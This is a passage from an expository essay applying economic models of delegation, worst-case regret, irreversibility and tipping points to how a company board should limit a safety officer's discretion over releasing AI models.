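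Armstrong's general principle is that the best range for a less reliable delegate lies inside the best range for a more reliable one. He calls one delegate more reliable than another if, in every state, she is less likely to miss the right decision by any given amount in either direction. Even the less reliable delegate's range includes the level the principal would prescribe with no delegate, which is why the caps in the table stay above 0.23. Armstrong suggests that maximum sentences may be more common than minimum ones because lawmakers mainly fear over-zealous judges, who need a cap but no floor.

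He also proposes appointing several delegates and averaging their recommendations, provided their leans are centred roughly on the principal's view. With a steep loss, the board would do better to take the lowest recommendation. Suppose two officers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of leaning by 0.5, and both recommend the level they really want. The expected loss is 1.18 if the board averages their recommendations and 0.36 if it takes the lower one, because it then goes too far only if both officers are biased. A single officer with the best cap gives 1.43. These results depend on the officers' leans being independent, and two officers with the same bonus scheme may well share a lean.

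If the officer's lean and the dangerous states both have heavy tails, no cap keeps the expected loss finite. When θ is far below 0, an officer with an extreme lean chooses the cap, and even a low cap is far too high. The board then needs someone else who can overrule her when she isn't cautious enough.

### Can the expected loss really be infinite?

The best-known argument that it can comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much consumption a society should give up now for one more unit of guaranteed consumption in the future. The extra unit is worth more if the future is poorer. If growth follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the average value of the unit is finite.

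In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate changes the bell curve into a similar-looking distribution with a power-law tail. The probability of a disaster then shrinks as a power of its size, while the value of extra consumption in that disaster grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outweighs the falling probability, so the average value of extra consumption is infinite. This holds for any finite number of observations. Weitzman calls this the *dismal theorem*.

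The theorem applies to the safety officer because the main term in the steep loss is also an exponential. If the right levels follow a bell curve with a known spread s, the best fixed rule has an expected loss of k²s²/2, which is 2.0 when s is 0.2. If the board has to estimate s from past models, the expected loss is infinite no matter how many models it has seen. Likewise, if the board estimates the spread of the officer's mistakes from her past decisions, free choice has an infinite expected loss even if she has no lean. A cap prevents this as long as θ can't fall below 0, because she can never exceed the right level by more than the cap.

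Weitzman makes the infinite result finite by setting a minimum below which consumption can't fall, based on how much people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. If those payments imply that a life is worth about 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is 1 per cent of today's consumption, and if they imply 1,000 times, it is 0.1 per cent. The result depends heavily on this minimum, which nobody can estimate well. He thinks the problem goes away only when people have strong prior reasons to believe that total damage is limited.

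Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem treats a total loss of consumption as infinitely bad. On that view, a society should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it will hit. He would treat such a loss as extremely bad but not infinitely so. He also argues that a heavy tail is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version, the likelihood of very low consumption c is proportional to c^q, and as consumption falls, the harm grows at a rate set by the aversion to risk, A. The expected loss is infinite only if A is at least q + 2. For example, it is finite with A = 2.5 and q = 1.5, and infinite with A = 3.5 and q = 1. In his reading, two historical databases of collapses in consumption did not have tails heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

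*Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem* objects on more technical grounds that the infinite result comes from a logarithmic approximation of the growth rate and an extreme ban on transferring wealth between generations. With an exact measure of growth, the price of insurance against disaster is unbounded only in a trivial case.

The steep loss is open to similar objections. The directors chose k by comparing errors of 0.2, which is no evidence that an excess of 2.23 causes a loss of 4.8 billion. A board that accepts this criticism can cap the loss at M. A floor for the cautious officer is then worth having only if M times the chance of a state far below 0 is less than about 0.24. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, M has to be below about 240, which is 55 times the loss from an ordinary excess of 0.2. So a board that thinks a catastrophe would be hundreds of times worse than a routine overshoot should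 still do without a floor, even with the loss capped.

The maximum loss, M, matters much less for the cap. With a 5 per cent chance of a biased officer, a cap of 0.46 keeps the loss below 90, so the cap stays at 0.46 for any M above 90. An M of 50 would raise it to 0.65.

Nordhaus similarly argues that extreme cases can dominate the expected loss without affecting the best policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, they shouldn't affect what a government does. Likewise, a danger the officer can't reduce shouldn't affect how much discretion the officer gets. If thieves have already copied a model's weights, letting the officer shut down the company's own copy doesn't stop anyone from running the stolen one.

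### When the firm can't pay for the damage

A regulatory agency may lean towards risk because it is close to the industry it oversees. *How much discretion for risk regulators?* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2012) analyses how much freedom a legislature should give such an agency. In the model, a firm's activity may cause an accident that harms other people. The firm can make the accident less likely by taking more care, but nobody can verify how much it takes. The legislature (Congress) delegates regulation to an agency that knows more about the potential harm and can tailor its policies to that knowledge, but the agency's policies are too favourable to industry.

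They conclude that the agency should have full discretion when the firm is solvent and only partial discretion when it isn't. A numerical example suggests why. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which makes it worth up to $1 million to society. A firm with $200 million in assets that must pay for any damage would also spend up to $1 million on it. A firm with $10 million in assets would spend no more than $100,000, because it can't lose more than it has. An agency that is too lenient with the larger firm does little harm, since that firm has its own reasons to be careful. With the smaller firm, the agency has to require up to $900,000 of spending that the firm wouldn't choose itself, and an agency that favours the firm will probably demand too little.

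Catastrophic harm from AI falls in the second case, however rich the developer. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay less than 0.2 per cent of the $600 trillion at which Posner values the loss from human extinction, and no one would be left to collect the money. A precaution that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $600 million to society but only $1 million to the developer. Less extreme disasters could also cost more than any developer owns. By this argument, an agency that leans towards the industry should not have full discretion over such risks.

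A legislature might cap the risk an agency may accept for larger harms but give it full discretion over smaller ones, such as the theft of one company's data, if the developer or its insurers can pay and the victims can prove who was responsible.

Making investors or business partners liable as well would increase the money available to pay damages. But Hiriart and Martimort (2005), in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, find that seizing more of a partner's wealth after an accident has no value when the regulator also controls the deals between the partner and the firm. Even where it has value, no group of investors could cover the losses from a global catastrophe.

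The agency isn't always biased towards industry. Hiriart and Martimort (2012), in *Le citoyen, l'expert et le politique*, argue that the incentives of those involved in regulating complex risks lead society to overestimate the cost of those risks, creating a bias towards excessive precaution.

### Does the officer really know more?

The case for discretion depends on the officer knowing something the board doesn't. For ordinary models she clearly does, but her knowledge comes from models her team has tested, none of which caused a catastrophe. Weitzman explains that experience can give a reasonable picture of the middle of a distribution but can't precisely determine how often extreme events happen.

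This is truer of some hazards than others. He thinks we know a good deal about the chance of a large asteroid strike, because astronomers understand the orbits and have records of past collisions. He lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable with climate change, but doesn't assess how much we know about that risk. There is no comparable record of past events for it.

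The outcome in the earlier example is worse if the officer's knowledge contains errors. Suppose she misreads θ by an amount that follows a bell curve, takes her reading at face value, and, as before, has a 5 per cent chance of being biased by 0.5.

| Typical size of her error (standard deviation) | Loss, free choice | Best cap | Loss, best cap | Loss, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 2.70 |
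| 0.1 | 12.6 | 0.46 | 1.64 | 2.70 |
| 0.2 | 60.6 | 0.38 | 2.22 | 2.70 |

Overestimates raise the loss far more than underestimates reduce it, so errors that average out to zero still raise the expected loss. If the board sets no cap, even an unbiased officer does worse than the fixed rule once the standard deviation of her errors exceeds about 0.16. With the best cap, she is still worth consulting at 0.2, but her advantage over the fixed rule has shrunk from 1.27 to 0.48. Armstrong likewise concludes that a delegate who shares the principal's aims but makes mistakes should have less discretion when mistakes are more likely.

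An officer who understands this can correct for it by aiming lower than her reading. If she shares the board's steep loss, she does best to subtract half of k times the square of her typical error from her reading, or 0.2 when that error is 0.2. If she also has no lean, this cuts the expected loss from 6.4 to 2.0. An apparent lean towards caution may therefore be a sensible response to poor information, in which case the board would do harm by overruling it.

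The table assumes that the officer's errors are about as large in every state, but they are likely to be larger in states nobody has seen. If she can't recognise the earlier model whose right level is −1, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, her tests give an ordinary reading between 0 and 1 and she approves that level. This case adds about 485 to the board's expected loss if she is free to choose, 14 if her cap is 0.46, and 2.2 under the fixed rule of 0.23. The earlier result that free choice is safe against extreme states therefore holds only if she can tell when she is in one. If she can't, the tightest limit does best.

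Uncertainty about the state is therefore not in itself a reason to give an expert more discretion. Armstrong finds that strong extra assumptions are needed to conclude that a more variable environment calls for more discretion. The right amount depends on how much of the variation the expert can detect.

The board can influence this through its choice of officer. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) studies a principal and an expert who want the same things but hold different beliefs. The principal does best to hire an expert who is more uncertain than she is, but whose beliefs are still fairly close to hers, because a less certain expert investigates more thoroughly. This favours a safety officer who isn't already convinced that new models are harmless.

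The board may also be able to measure how well she detects unusual dangers. An outside team could secretly modify some test models to have a dangerous ability, and the board could count how many her team catches. If her team misses most of them, her freedom to be cautious gives the board little protection, and the board should set the cap close to the level it would choose without her. If her team catches nearly all of them, she deserves more discretion, though the exercise covers only the kinds of danger the outside team thought of.

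## Choosing a rule when the probabilities are unknown

The caps so far depend on how likely each state is. A board releasing the first model of a new kind may not trust any estimate of those probabilities, but it can still compare rules by how badly each could turn out.

The usual measure is *worst-case regret*. A rule's regret in a given state is the board's loss under that rule minus the loss it would have had if it had known the state. The largest regret across all states is the rule's worst-case regret, and the board picks the rule with the smallest. The subtraction removes harm that the board couldn't have prevented. If a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, the worst loss may be the same under every rule, so comparing worst losses wouldn't help the board choose. In the running example, a board that knew θ would lose nothing, so regret and loss are the same.

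### Full freedom or none

*Delegation without Priors* applies this measure to the running example, where losses are squared errors. The board knows the officer's lean and the range of θ, but not how likely any state is. If the board can't use a lottery, the lowest worst-case loss it can guarantee is the smaller of b² and 1/4.

If the officer's decision depends at all on what she sees, the list must contain either a level she wants in some state, where the board loses b², or a level above 1 + b, which is more than b too high in every state. If her decision doesn't depend on what she sees, access is always at one level, which must be wrong by at least 1/2 when θ is 0 or when θ is 1. So the board should give her full freedom if her lean b is below one half, and none if it is above.

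This overstates the case for removing the cap. With a lean of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, the officer's choice is never more than 0.2 too high or too low, so the guarantee is still 0.04. The cap does at least as well in every state as letting her choose any level, and better in most of the high ones, so a board with no probabilities still has a reason to set it.

### What a lottery adds

The board can improve the guarantee by randomizing part of the rule. Suppose the lean is 0.5, so free choice and the best fixed level each risk a loss of 0.25. In the paper's example, the board fixes access at 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the officer choose any level from 0.5 to 1.

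- When θ is 0, the fixed level costs 0.0625 and her choice of 0.5 costs 0.25, which averages 3/16 (0.1875).
- When θ is 0.5, she chooses 1, and the average is again 3/16.
- When θ is 1, the fixed level costs 0.5625 and her choice costs nothing, which also averages 3/16.

The average is lower in every other state. The two lists do badly in different places, so mixing them lowers the worst result.

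The best lottery of all has a *default* level that is always available:

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).

The officer may never choose a level between a₀ and 2b − a₀. The board sometimes offers her a range of levels above this gap, and it draws the range's floor and ceiling at random. The worst-case expected loss is a₀².

The gap keeps the officer at the default in the lowest state. There she wants b, which is slightly more than a₀, and she would move up to it if she could. But the top of the gap, which is the floor set by the board, is as far above b as the default is below it, so she has no reason to leave the default. In higher states she leaves once the level she wants is past the midpoint between the default and the floor.

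Randomizing access helps by discouraging the officer from exaggerating θ. With squared errors, both sides care only about a lottery's average and variance. The board wants average access to rise with θ but stay below what the officer wants, and that alone would always lead her to exaggerate. If a higher average also brings more variance, which she dislikes, she no longer gains by exaggerating. The board dislikes the variance too, so it is also worse off for using it, as it is with the burdensome exceptions described earlier.

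| Lean b | Best guarantee without a lottery | Default | Gap | Guarantee with the best lottery | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.198 | 0.198 to 0.202 | 0.0393 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.285 | 0.285 to 0.315 | 0.0815 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.355 | 0.355 to 0.445 | 0.1263 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.408 | 0.408 to 0.592 | 0.1665 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.2500 | 0.472 | 0.472 to 0.928 | 0.2228 | 11% |

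For the officer with a lean of 0.2, the gap is less than 0.004 wide and the lottery hardly improves the guarantee. The lottery helps most when the lean is one half, where without it the board would be indifferent between trusting her completely and ignoring her.

The paper also derives the distribution of states under which no other rule can do better. With a lean of 0.2, the likelihood falls at a proportional rate of 5 as θ rises from 0 to 0.8, and θ is exactly 1 with a probability of about 2 per cent. That rate is 1/b, the borderline at which a gap starts to help when the probabilities are known. The average right level under this distribution is 0.198, the same as the default, so a board that faced it would do equally well by fixing access at 0.198 without asking the officer. Few boards would believe in such a distribution, but the paper's guarantee holds whether they do or not.

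The best rule takes a different shape if the lean varies with the state. In one of the paper's examples, the lean rises from 0.1 in the lowest state to 0.6 in the highest. The board can then let the officer choose freely in low states, and the best rule is a cap drawn at random, with no gap.

*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), one of the two papers combined in *Delegation without Priors*, shows that the pattern is reversed if the officer leans towards caution. With a lean of 0.2, the mirror image of the rule in the table has a default of 0.802. The officer could always approve fairly wide access, and she could go much lower only when the draw allowed it. A board worried about catastrophe would be unlikely to accept this rule as a remedy for slightly too much caution. The rule follows from treating errors in both directions as equally bad.

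### Can a board defend a lottery?

The guarantee holds only on average over the draw, and the board draws once for each release. In the example with a lean of 0.5, the draw may fix access at 0.25 when the right level is 1. The loss is then 0.5625, more than twice the worst loss under free choice. A company that releases many models of similar importance can expect good and bad draws to balance out, but a company can't expect this when it makes a single irreversible decision.

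After an accident, the directors would also have to explain to the public that the officer was free to approve wide access that month because of a draw. The directors would be tempted to draw again whenever they disliked the result, and an officer who expected this would behave differently from the start.

*Delegation without Priors* describes a less conspicuous procedure that leads to the same result. The board announces the floor of the higher range, the officer decides whether to request that range or stay at the default, and a second draw determines whether she gets it. The paper compares this to capital budgeting in firms, where a project stays at its routine level of investment until it passes a review and then gets a much larger budget with some room for choice. Unlike a draw, however, a real review looks at evidence, so if the board has reviewers who can learn anything useful about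 the model, it will probably do better to consult them.

Jia concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but mentions large field experiments in which banks extended credit lines at random. Those banks risked at most some bad debt. If the officer's bias is small, the 2 per cent gain from a lottery doesn't justify the trouble. If the bias is closer to one half, the gain is large enough to take seriously, though looking for a less biased officer would usually be simpler.

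### A steep loss does not always favour rigid rules

*Delegation without Priors* assumes that loss is quadratic and that the state lies within known bounds. A steep one-sided loss need not make a board that plans for the worst more rigid, as the figures below show. These are original calculations for the running example, with k = 10 and a lean of 0.2.

Free choice gives the board a loss of 4.39 in every state, as before. A fixed level is too high when θ is 0 and too low when θ is 1. The fixed level with the smallest worst-case loss is 0.23, which gives a loss of 6.70 in both of those states. Free choice is therefore clearly better in the worst case. If all states are equally likely, the fixed level is better on average, with a loss of only 2.70.

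| Rule | Loss in the worst state | Average loss, all states equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Cap of 0.46 | 4.39 | 2.40 |
| Fixed level of 0.23 | 6.70 | 2.70 |
| Fixed level of 0.15 with probability 1/4, otherwise a cap of 0.65 | 3.80 | 2.67 |

The cap of 0.46, the best one for equally likely states, makes the largest shortfall as bad as the officer's usual excess, so the loss is at most 4.39 in every state. A tighter cap would raise this maximum, and a looser one would leave it unchanged. As long as θ stays between 0 and 1, a board that knows nothing about the probabilities can adopt this cap and never do worse than under free choice.

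The lottery in the last row lowers the worst expected loss by 13 per cent, compared with 2 per cent under quadratic loss. It is a simple lottery found by trial, so a better one might exist.

The argument for full freedom or none requires only that the loss grow as the officer goes further past the right level, so it applies here too. The switch from full freedom to none comes at a lean of 0.23 instead of 0.5, or at 0.77 if the officer leans towards caution. A board reasoning from the worst case should therefore leave even a very cautious officer in charge, and fix the level only when the lean towards caution exceeds 0.77.

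### The answer depends on which cases the board admits

Critics of worst-case reasoning object that the designer can get any answer by choosing which cases to include. With the steep loss, three modest changes to the assumptions give three different results, which strongly supports this objection.

If the officer can misread θ by up to 0.05, she may set the level 0.25 too high. The loss is then 8.68, and the fixed level is better again. An error of just over 0.03 is enough to make it better.

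Suppose instead that she reads θ perfectly but it can be as low as −1. Free choice still leads to a loss of 4.39, while the best fixed level can now lead to a loss of 16.0. If θ has no lower bound, the worst-case loss from any fixed level is unlimited. McGovern and colleagues report that Carrasco and Moreira similarly found in 2013 that full delegation is optimal when the range of states is unbounded.

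Replacing the steep loss with the earlier cliff at a margin of 0.1 changes the result again. When D is 1, the worst-case loss is 1.04 under free choice and at most 0.81 under a fixed level of 0.1. The fixed level has the lower worst-case loss whenever D is above 0.6.

"Plan for the worst" is indeed an incomplete instruction. But averaging over guessed probabilities has the same problem, since the board's guesses about rare states can determine the result just as easily. Worst-case reasoning at least makes it easy to see which assumption is responsible. Here the directors would have to decide how far the officer can misread her tests, how dangerous a model could be, and whether harm jumps. They can partly measure the first. If they can't agree on the other two, they should look for a rule that does tolerably well under each of the competing assumptions. A low cap that leaves the officer free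 to be as cautious as she likes is a reasonable candidate.

### Unknown states and unknown preferences

Other recent papers on delegation under uncertainty recommend unbroken ranges, because they assume that the board is ignorant of something else.

Jia assumes that the board knows the average right level but not how the states are spread around it. The best rule is then for the board to draw a cap at random, reveal it, and let the officer choose freely below it. With a lean of 0.2 and an average of 0.5, on the scale of the running example, the cap has a 50 per cent chance of being 1 and about a 4 per cent chance of being 0.5. Otherwise it falls in between, more often near the top. The expected loss is at most 0.0367, while no fixed cap can guarantee less than 0.04. The rule still works well if the board is slightly wrong about the average. If the true average is 0.4, the expected loss is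 at most 0.0384.

This rule has no gap because Jia's main result assumes an average above the officer's lean. When the board knows nothing, the worst distribution has an average just below the lean (0.198 against 0.2), so this assumption excludes it. When the average is below the lean, Jia finds that a random cap alone is no longer the best rule. Hu and Li analysed a known average in 2023 and, according to *Delegation without Priors*, also arrived at an unbroken range. Jia explains that they considered only rules without a lottery.

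In *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025), the board knows how likely the states are and which level the officer would like best, but not how she chooses when she can't have that level. If her favourite falls in a gap between permitted levels, she might take either edge, and the board must assume the worse one. Filling the gap then never hurts, so with a single decision the best list of permitted levels is always an unbroken range, whatever the distribution of states.

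This matters for the earlier gap between 0.2 and 0.4, which cut the board's average loss in the affected states from 4.39 to 4.24 if the officer's own loss was steep. If she always took the upper edge of the gap, that average would be about 22. The gain depends on knowing her second choices, and the possible damage is far larger.

When the officer makes several decisions, the board's uncertainty about her preferences can increase or reduce the discretion it should give her. In one of their examples, she sets two quantities at once and wants to respond fully to the evidence, while the board wants only a fraction λ of that response. If the board knows how she trades one quantity against the other, and the states are spread evenly over a disc, it should let her move part of the way from the centre. The permitted distance is 0.25 of the full range if λ is 0.4 and 0.43 if λ is 0.6. If the board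 doesn't know how she makes that trade-off, it should give her no discretion when λ is 0.4 and complete discretion when λ is 0.6. Dworczak and Smolin's *Robust Trust* (2026) also deals with unknown preferences.

Whether the board should link related decisions also depends on what it knows. Fixing the total of two levels helped in the earlier example, where the states were assumed to be independent and equally likely. If both right levels turn out to be 0, a fixed total of 1 produces a loss of 0.5, whereas letting an officer with a lean of 0.2 choose freely on both produces a loss of 0.08. McGovern and colleagues prove, under certain symmetry conditions, that a board gains nothing by linking the decisions if it knows nothing about how the states vary or move together.

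### Unknown learning and the case for a hard quota

In all these models, the officer knows the state from the start. With a new technology, the people in charge may not know what their experts will be able to find out, or how quickly. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator in that position.

In one model, a developer raises the level of a technology and can't lower it again. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer and a regulator start with the same probability that it is beneficial, but the developer privately learns more as it proceeds, and the regulator doesn't know how it learns. For any given belief, the developer would go at least as far as the regulator would, for example because it doesn't bear all of the harm. The regulator sets a fee that depends on the level at which the developer stops, and can make it high enough to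 amount to a ban. It looks for the fee schedule with the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn.

The best schedule can be simple. The developer pays a flat fee to take part, pays nothing for each further step, and must stop at a hard quota.

- The regulator sets the flat fee at the most the developer would pay if it expected to learn nothing. Any learning makes taking part more attractive, so the regulator is sure of the money.
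- Because further steps cost nothing extra, the developer's response to bad news isn't distorted. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.
- The quota guards against *weak optimism*, in which the developer stays just confident enough to continue although the regulator, with the same belief, would stop.

To put numbers on one of their examples of payoffs, suppose a beneficial technology at level l is worth l to both the developer and society, while a harmful one causes a loss of e^l to the developer and ten times as much to society. Leaving aside anything it may learn later, the developer takes another small step if the odds that the technology is beneficial are better than e^l to 1. The regulator would want odds ten times better. At level 3, a developer that is 96 per cent sure the technology is beneficial carries on, while the regulator would want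 to be 99.5 per cent sure.

If the regulator uses only a tax that rises in proportion to the level, then in the worst case the developer learns nothing for a while. After that, bad news could arrive at any moment, and its absence makes the developer just optimistic enough to go on. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this a natural pattern for rare, extreme harms, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, since every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. They show that the regulator's losses can be unlimited without a quota.

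Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms may test new products under supervision and within limits. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo would also adjust the quota if the regulator learns too, raising or lowering it with the regulator's own beliefs and ignoring any change in the developer's. A regulator with no experts of its own therefore has no sound basis for changing the quota.

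Like a cap for the safety officer, the rule gives complete freedom up to a limit and none beyond it. It falls between full freedom and none because this regulator still trusts one probability, the initial chance that the technology is beneficial. That is a demanding assumption for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme risk differed by a factor of about 100. In the numerical example, multiplying the odds of harm by 100 lowers the level at which the regulator would stop by about 4.6, twice the 2.3 that separates the regulator from the developer. Two regulators with different but reasonable estimates could therefore disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the developer.

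The model also assumes that the regulator can observe the level the developer has reached and can enforce the quota. It leaves out liability after the event, though liability would have little effect on a developer that can't pay for the damage.

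## Limiting steps that cannot be undone

The rules so far limit how far the officer may go. When a step cannot be undone, the board must also decide how soon she may take it, because a company that publishes a model's weights on Monday cannot take them back if a bad test result arrives on Friday. The worked figures are original calculations unless otherwise attributed.

### What waiting is worth

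Suppose the company already offers a model through its own servers and is considering publishing the weights. Publishing them would bring an extra benefit of 10 a year if the model is harmless and a loss of 30 a year if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 20 per cent, and only the next two years count.

Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, or 4 in total, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours it. But suppose tests that finish within a year will show whether the model is dangerous. If the company waits, it gains nothing in the first year and publishes in the second only if the model is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as publishing now.

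Arrow and Fisher made this argument about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who leaves a valley wild can still build on it later, but nobody can turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore develop less today than one who ignores that prospect, even if he cares only about the average outcome, as the company does here.

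Economists call the gain *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. The table shows what happens to the example when one of these is missing.

| What the company does | Value if the truth comes out after a year | Value if no news arrives |
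|---|---|---|
| Publishes now and can't withdraw | 4 | 4 |
| Waits a year, then decides | 8 | 2 |
| Publishes now and could withdraw | 10 | 4 |

If the company could withdraw the weights, it should publish at once, because it would get the first year's benefit and could still stop later. If it could learn nothing new by waiting, the delay would only lose a year of benefit.

In practice the news may not arrive. If it arrives with probability z, waiting is worth 2 + 6z, so waiting is better than publishing now if z is above one third. The same formula covers a test that catches a dangerous model with probability z and never raises a false alarm. Over ten years instead of two, publishing now is worth 20 and waiting one year is worth 18 + 54z, so a 4 per cent chance of news makes waiting better. Even a small chance of learning something is enough to justify a short delay before a long commitment.

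Economists measure the gain in two ways, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, which in the two-year example is 8 − 2 = 6. The option value used in investment theory is the net gain from waiting, which is 8 − 4 = 4. The delay costs the company 2, and an advocate of delay who gives the gain as 6 leaves out that cost.

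Waiting can lose more than it does in the example. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes lasts until acting is no longer useful. If a competitor's release during the year halved the benefit of a harmless model, waiting would be worth only 4, no better than publishing now.

An officer who leans towards risk is also impatient. Suppose she knows everything the board knows but counts only half of the harm, perhaps because it would fall on other people. To her, publishing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8, so she publishes. But once the results are in, she wants what the board wants, because even counting half of the harm, she thinks a dangerous model isn't worth publishing. The board can therefore solve the whole problem by forbidding publication until the tests are finished.

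### Sunstein's two principles

Any rule that singles out irreversible steps has to define them. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, and that irreversibility remains poorly defined although some versions of the precautionary principle depend on it. A board could define a step as irreversible to the extent that it removes choices the company would want if it later received bad news.

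Sunstein, a legal scholar, has argued that a general instruction to take precautions gives no guidance, since precautions carry risks too. He offers two narrower principles. Under his principle for irreversible harm, regulators who don't know how likely or how large a harm is should be willing to pay something to keep the power to prevent it later, which is Arrow and Fisher's argument in legal form. Under his principle for catastrophic harm, regulators should give special attention to the worst outcomes even when these are unlikely, mainly because people tend to neglect the expected loss from very improbable disasters and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

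He limits both principles. Regulators should pay for flexibility only up to what it is worth, so in the example a delay that cost 7 would be too expensive. Caution can also cause irreversible or catastrophic harm, as described earlier. He would therefore have regulators look for both kinds of harm on each side of the decision, then choose the cheapest precaution that works.

For the board, the principle about irreversible harm affects when the officer may act, and the principle about catastrophic harm affects how far she may go. Publishing the weights of a weak model is irreversible but not catastrophic, so it requires only a short wait for test results. A hosted model that could help someone make a pathogen in an afternoon requires a low cap on how far she may go, even though the company can switch the model off.

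### An unknown tipping point

The company in the example could run tests, but sometimes the only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) analyses how a constitution should limit decision-makers who have only that evidence.

In their model, society chooses a level of activity x at every moment, such as how much fossil fuel to burn. The immediate benefit is ζx − x²/2, which is largest when x equals ζ. Activity also adds to a stock that never shrinks. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe may strike at any time, with a probability of about Δ a year, and would end all benefits permanently. With probability q, the tipping point is at zero, so society has already crossed it. Otherwise it is at a known higher level. Nobody can tell which until the stock reaches the higher level, by which point society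 has certainly crossed the tipping point.

Published model weights resemble this stock, because each release adds to what the public can run and no later decision can subtract from it.

A planner who knew that the tipping point lay ahead would keep the activity below ζ, because each addition to the stock brings the danger closer. Guillouet and Martimort call this the *irreversibility effect*. Once the tipping point has certainly been passed, more stock no longer adds to the danger, so the effect disappears and the planner returns to ζ.

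Uncertainty gives her a further reason to go slowly. If society survives for t years, the chance that it crossed the tipping point at the start falls to

q(t) = qe^(−Δt) / (1 − q + qe^(−Δt)).

With q at 20 per cent and Δ at 5 per cent a year, the chance is 16 per cent after five quiet years and 13 per cent after ten. So if the stock takes ten years to reach a given size instead of five, the planner then has more reason to believe that the future is still worth protecting. Guillouet and Martimort call this the *pseudo-learning effect*, because the only evidence is time passing without a catastrophe. It makes her more cautious than she would be if she knew where the tipping point was.

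### Why a succession of office-holders goes too fast

Now suppose a long line of office-holders makes these decisions, each in charge for only a moment. Each one sees the size of the stock but starts with the same fixed belief, a probability p that society has already crossed the tipping point, and ignores the years of survival before her term. Guillouet and Martimort suggest this may happen because institutional memory is limited or because politicians cater to voters with distorted beliefs.

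The irreversibility effect remains after this change, since every office-holder can see that a larger stock is more dangerous. The pseudo-learning effect disappears, because it worked by giving later decision-makers better grounds for optimism, which these successors would ignore. Office-holders then have no reason to slow down for the sake of that evidence, so activity tends to be too high in the early years.

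Guillouet and Martimort assume that a constitution can't prescribe an action for every size of the stock, but that it can fix the level of activity for a short time at the start. Whether it should push activity down or up depends on how p compares with q:

- If office-holders are too pessimistic (p is greater than q), the constitution should set a cap, provided the higher tipping point is either near enough or far enough away.
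- If they are too optimistic (p is less than q), it may do better to set a floor.

So the people who need a cap are those who think society has probably already crossed the tipping point. They expect a catastrophe whatever they do, so they see less left to protect and take more of the benefit now. An office-holder who is certain that society has crossed it chooses ζ, just as someone with no concern for the future would.

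The next table gives activity as a share of ζ, calculated from their formulas. It assumes that the higher tipping point is very near and that Δ and the discount rate are both 5 per cent a year.

| Society's belief that it has crossed the tipping point | Office-holder's belief | Society's own choice | Office-holder's choice | Best limit at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.95 | Cap of 0.79 |
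| 80% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.77 | Floor of 0.97 |

A candidate for safety officer who talks at length about how dangerous AI is may still lean towards taking risks if she thinks dangerous capabilities are already loose and can't be recalled. A board would easily miss this in an interview, so it should ask her separately how bad a disaster would be and how much a cautious decision today could still prevent.

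Guillouet and Martimort prove this result only for a limit that lasts a vanishingly short time, so it gives the direction of the limit but not how long to keep it. They show that a cap is justified when the higher tipping point is near or far, but do not settle the cases in between. They say the reasoning would still hold with more possible tipping points and with poor measurement of the stock, but they do not prove this.

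The most important limitation is that the model assumes these office-holders have no expertise. Their only private information is the current stock, and the model assumes their belief is wrong. A real officer might be pessimistic because she has seen something the directors haven't, and then a cap would stop her from acting on the better estimate. Before applying the result, the board has to check whether her pessimism comes from evidence or from a view she already held.

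Guillouet and Martimort also suggest that institutions that retain information when staff change, such as independent agencies with long horizons, would behave more like the planner and need blunt caps less. Where turnover is high and people dispute the evidence, simple early limits are more useful.

### When the delegate chooses the moment

In most of these models, the board worries about how wide a release the officer will approve, but it may instead worry about when the officer will approve it. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies a one-off step, such as launching a product or drilling an oil well, where an informed but biased delegate knows the right moment. Because the principal can always act later but never earlier, whether the delegate prefers to act too early or too late determines whether the principal needs to hand over any authority.

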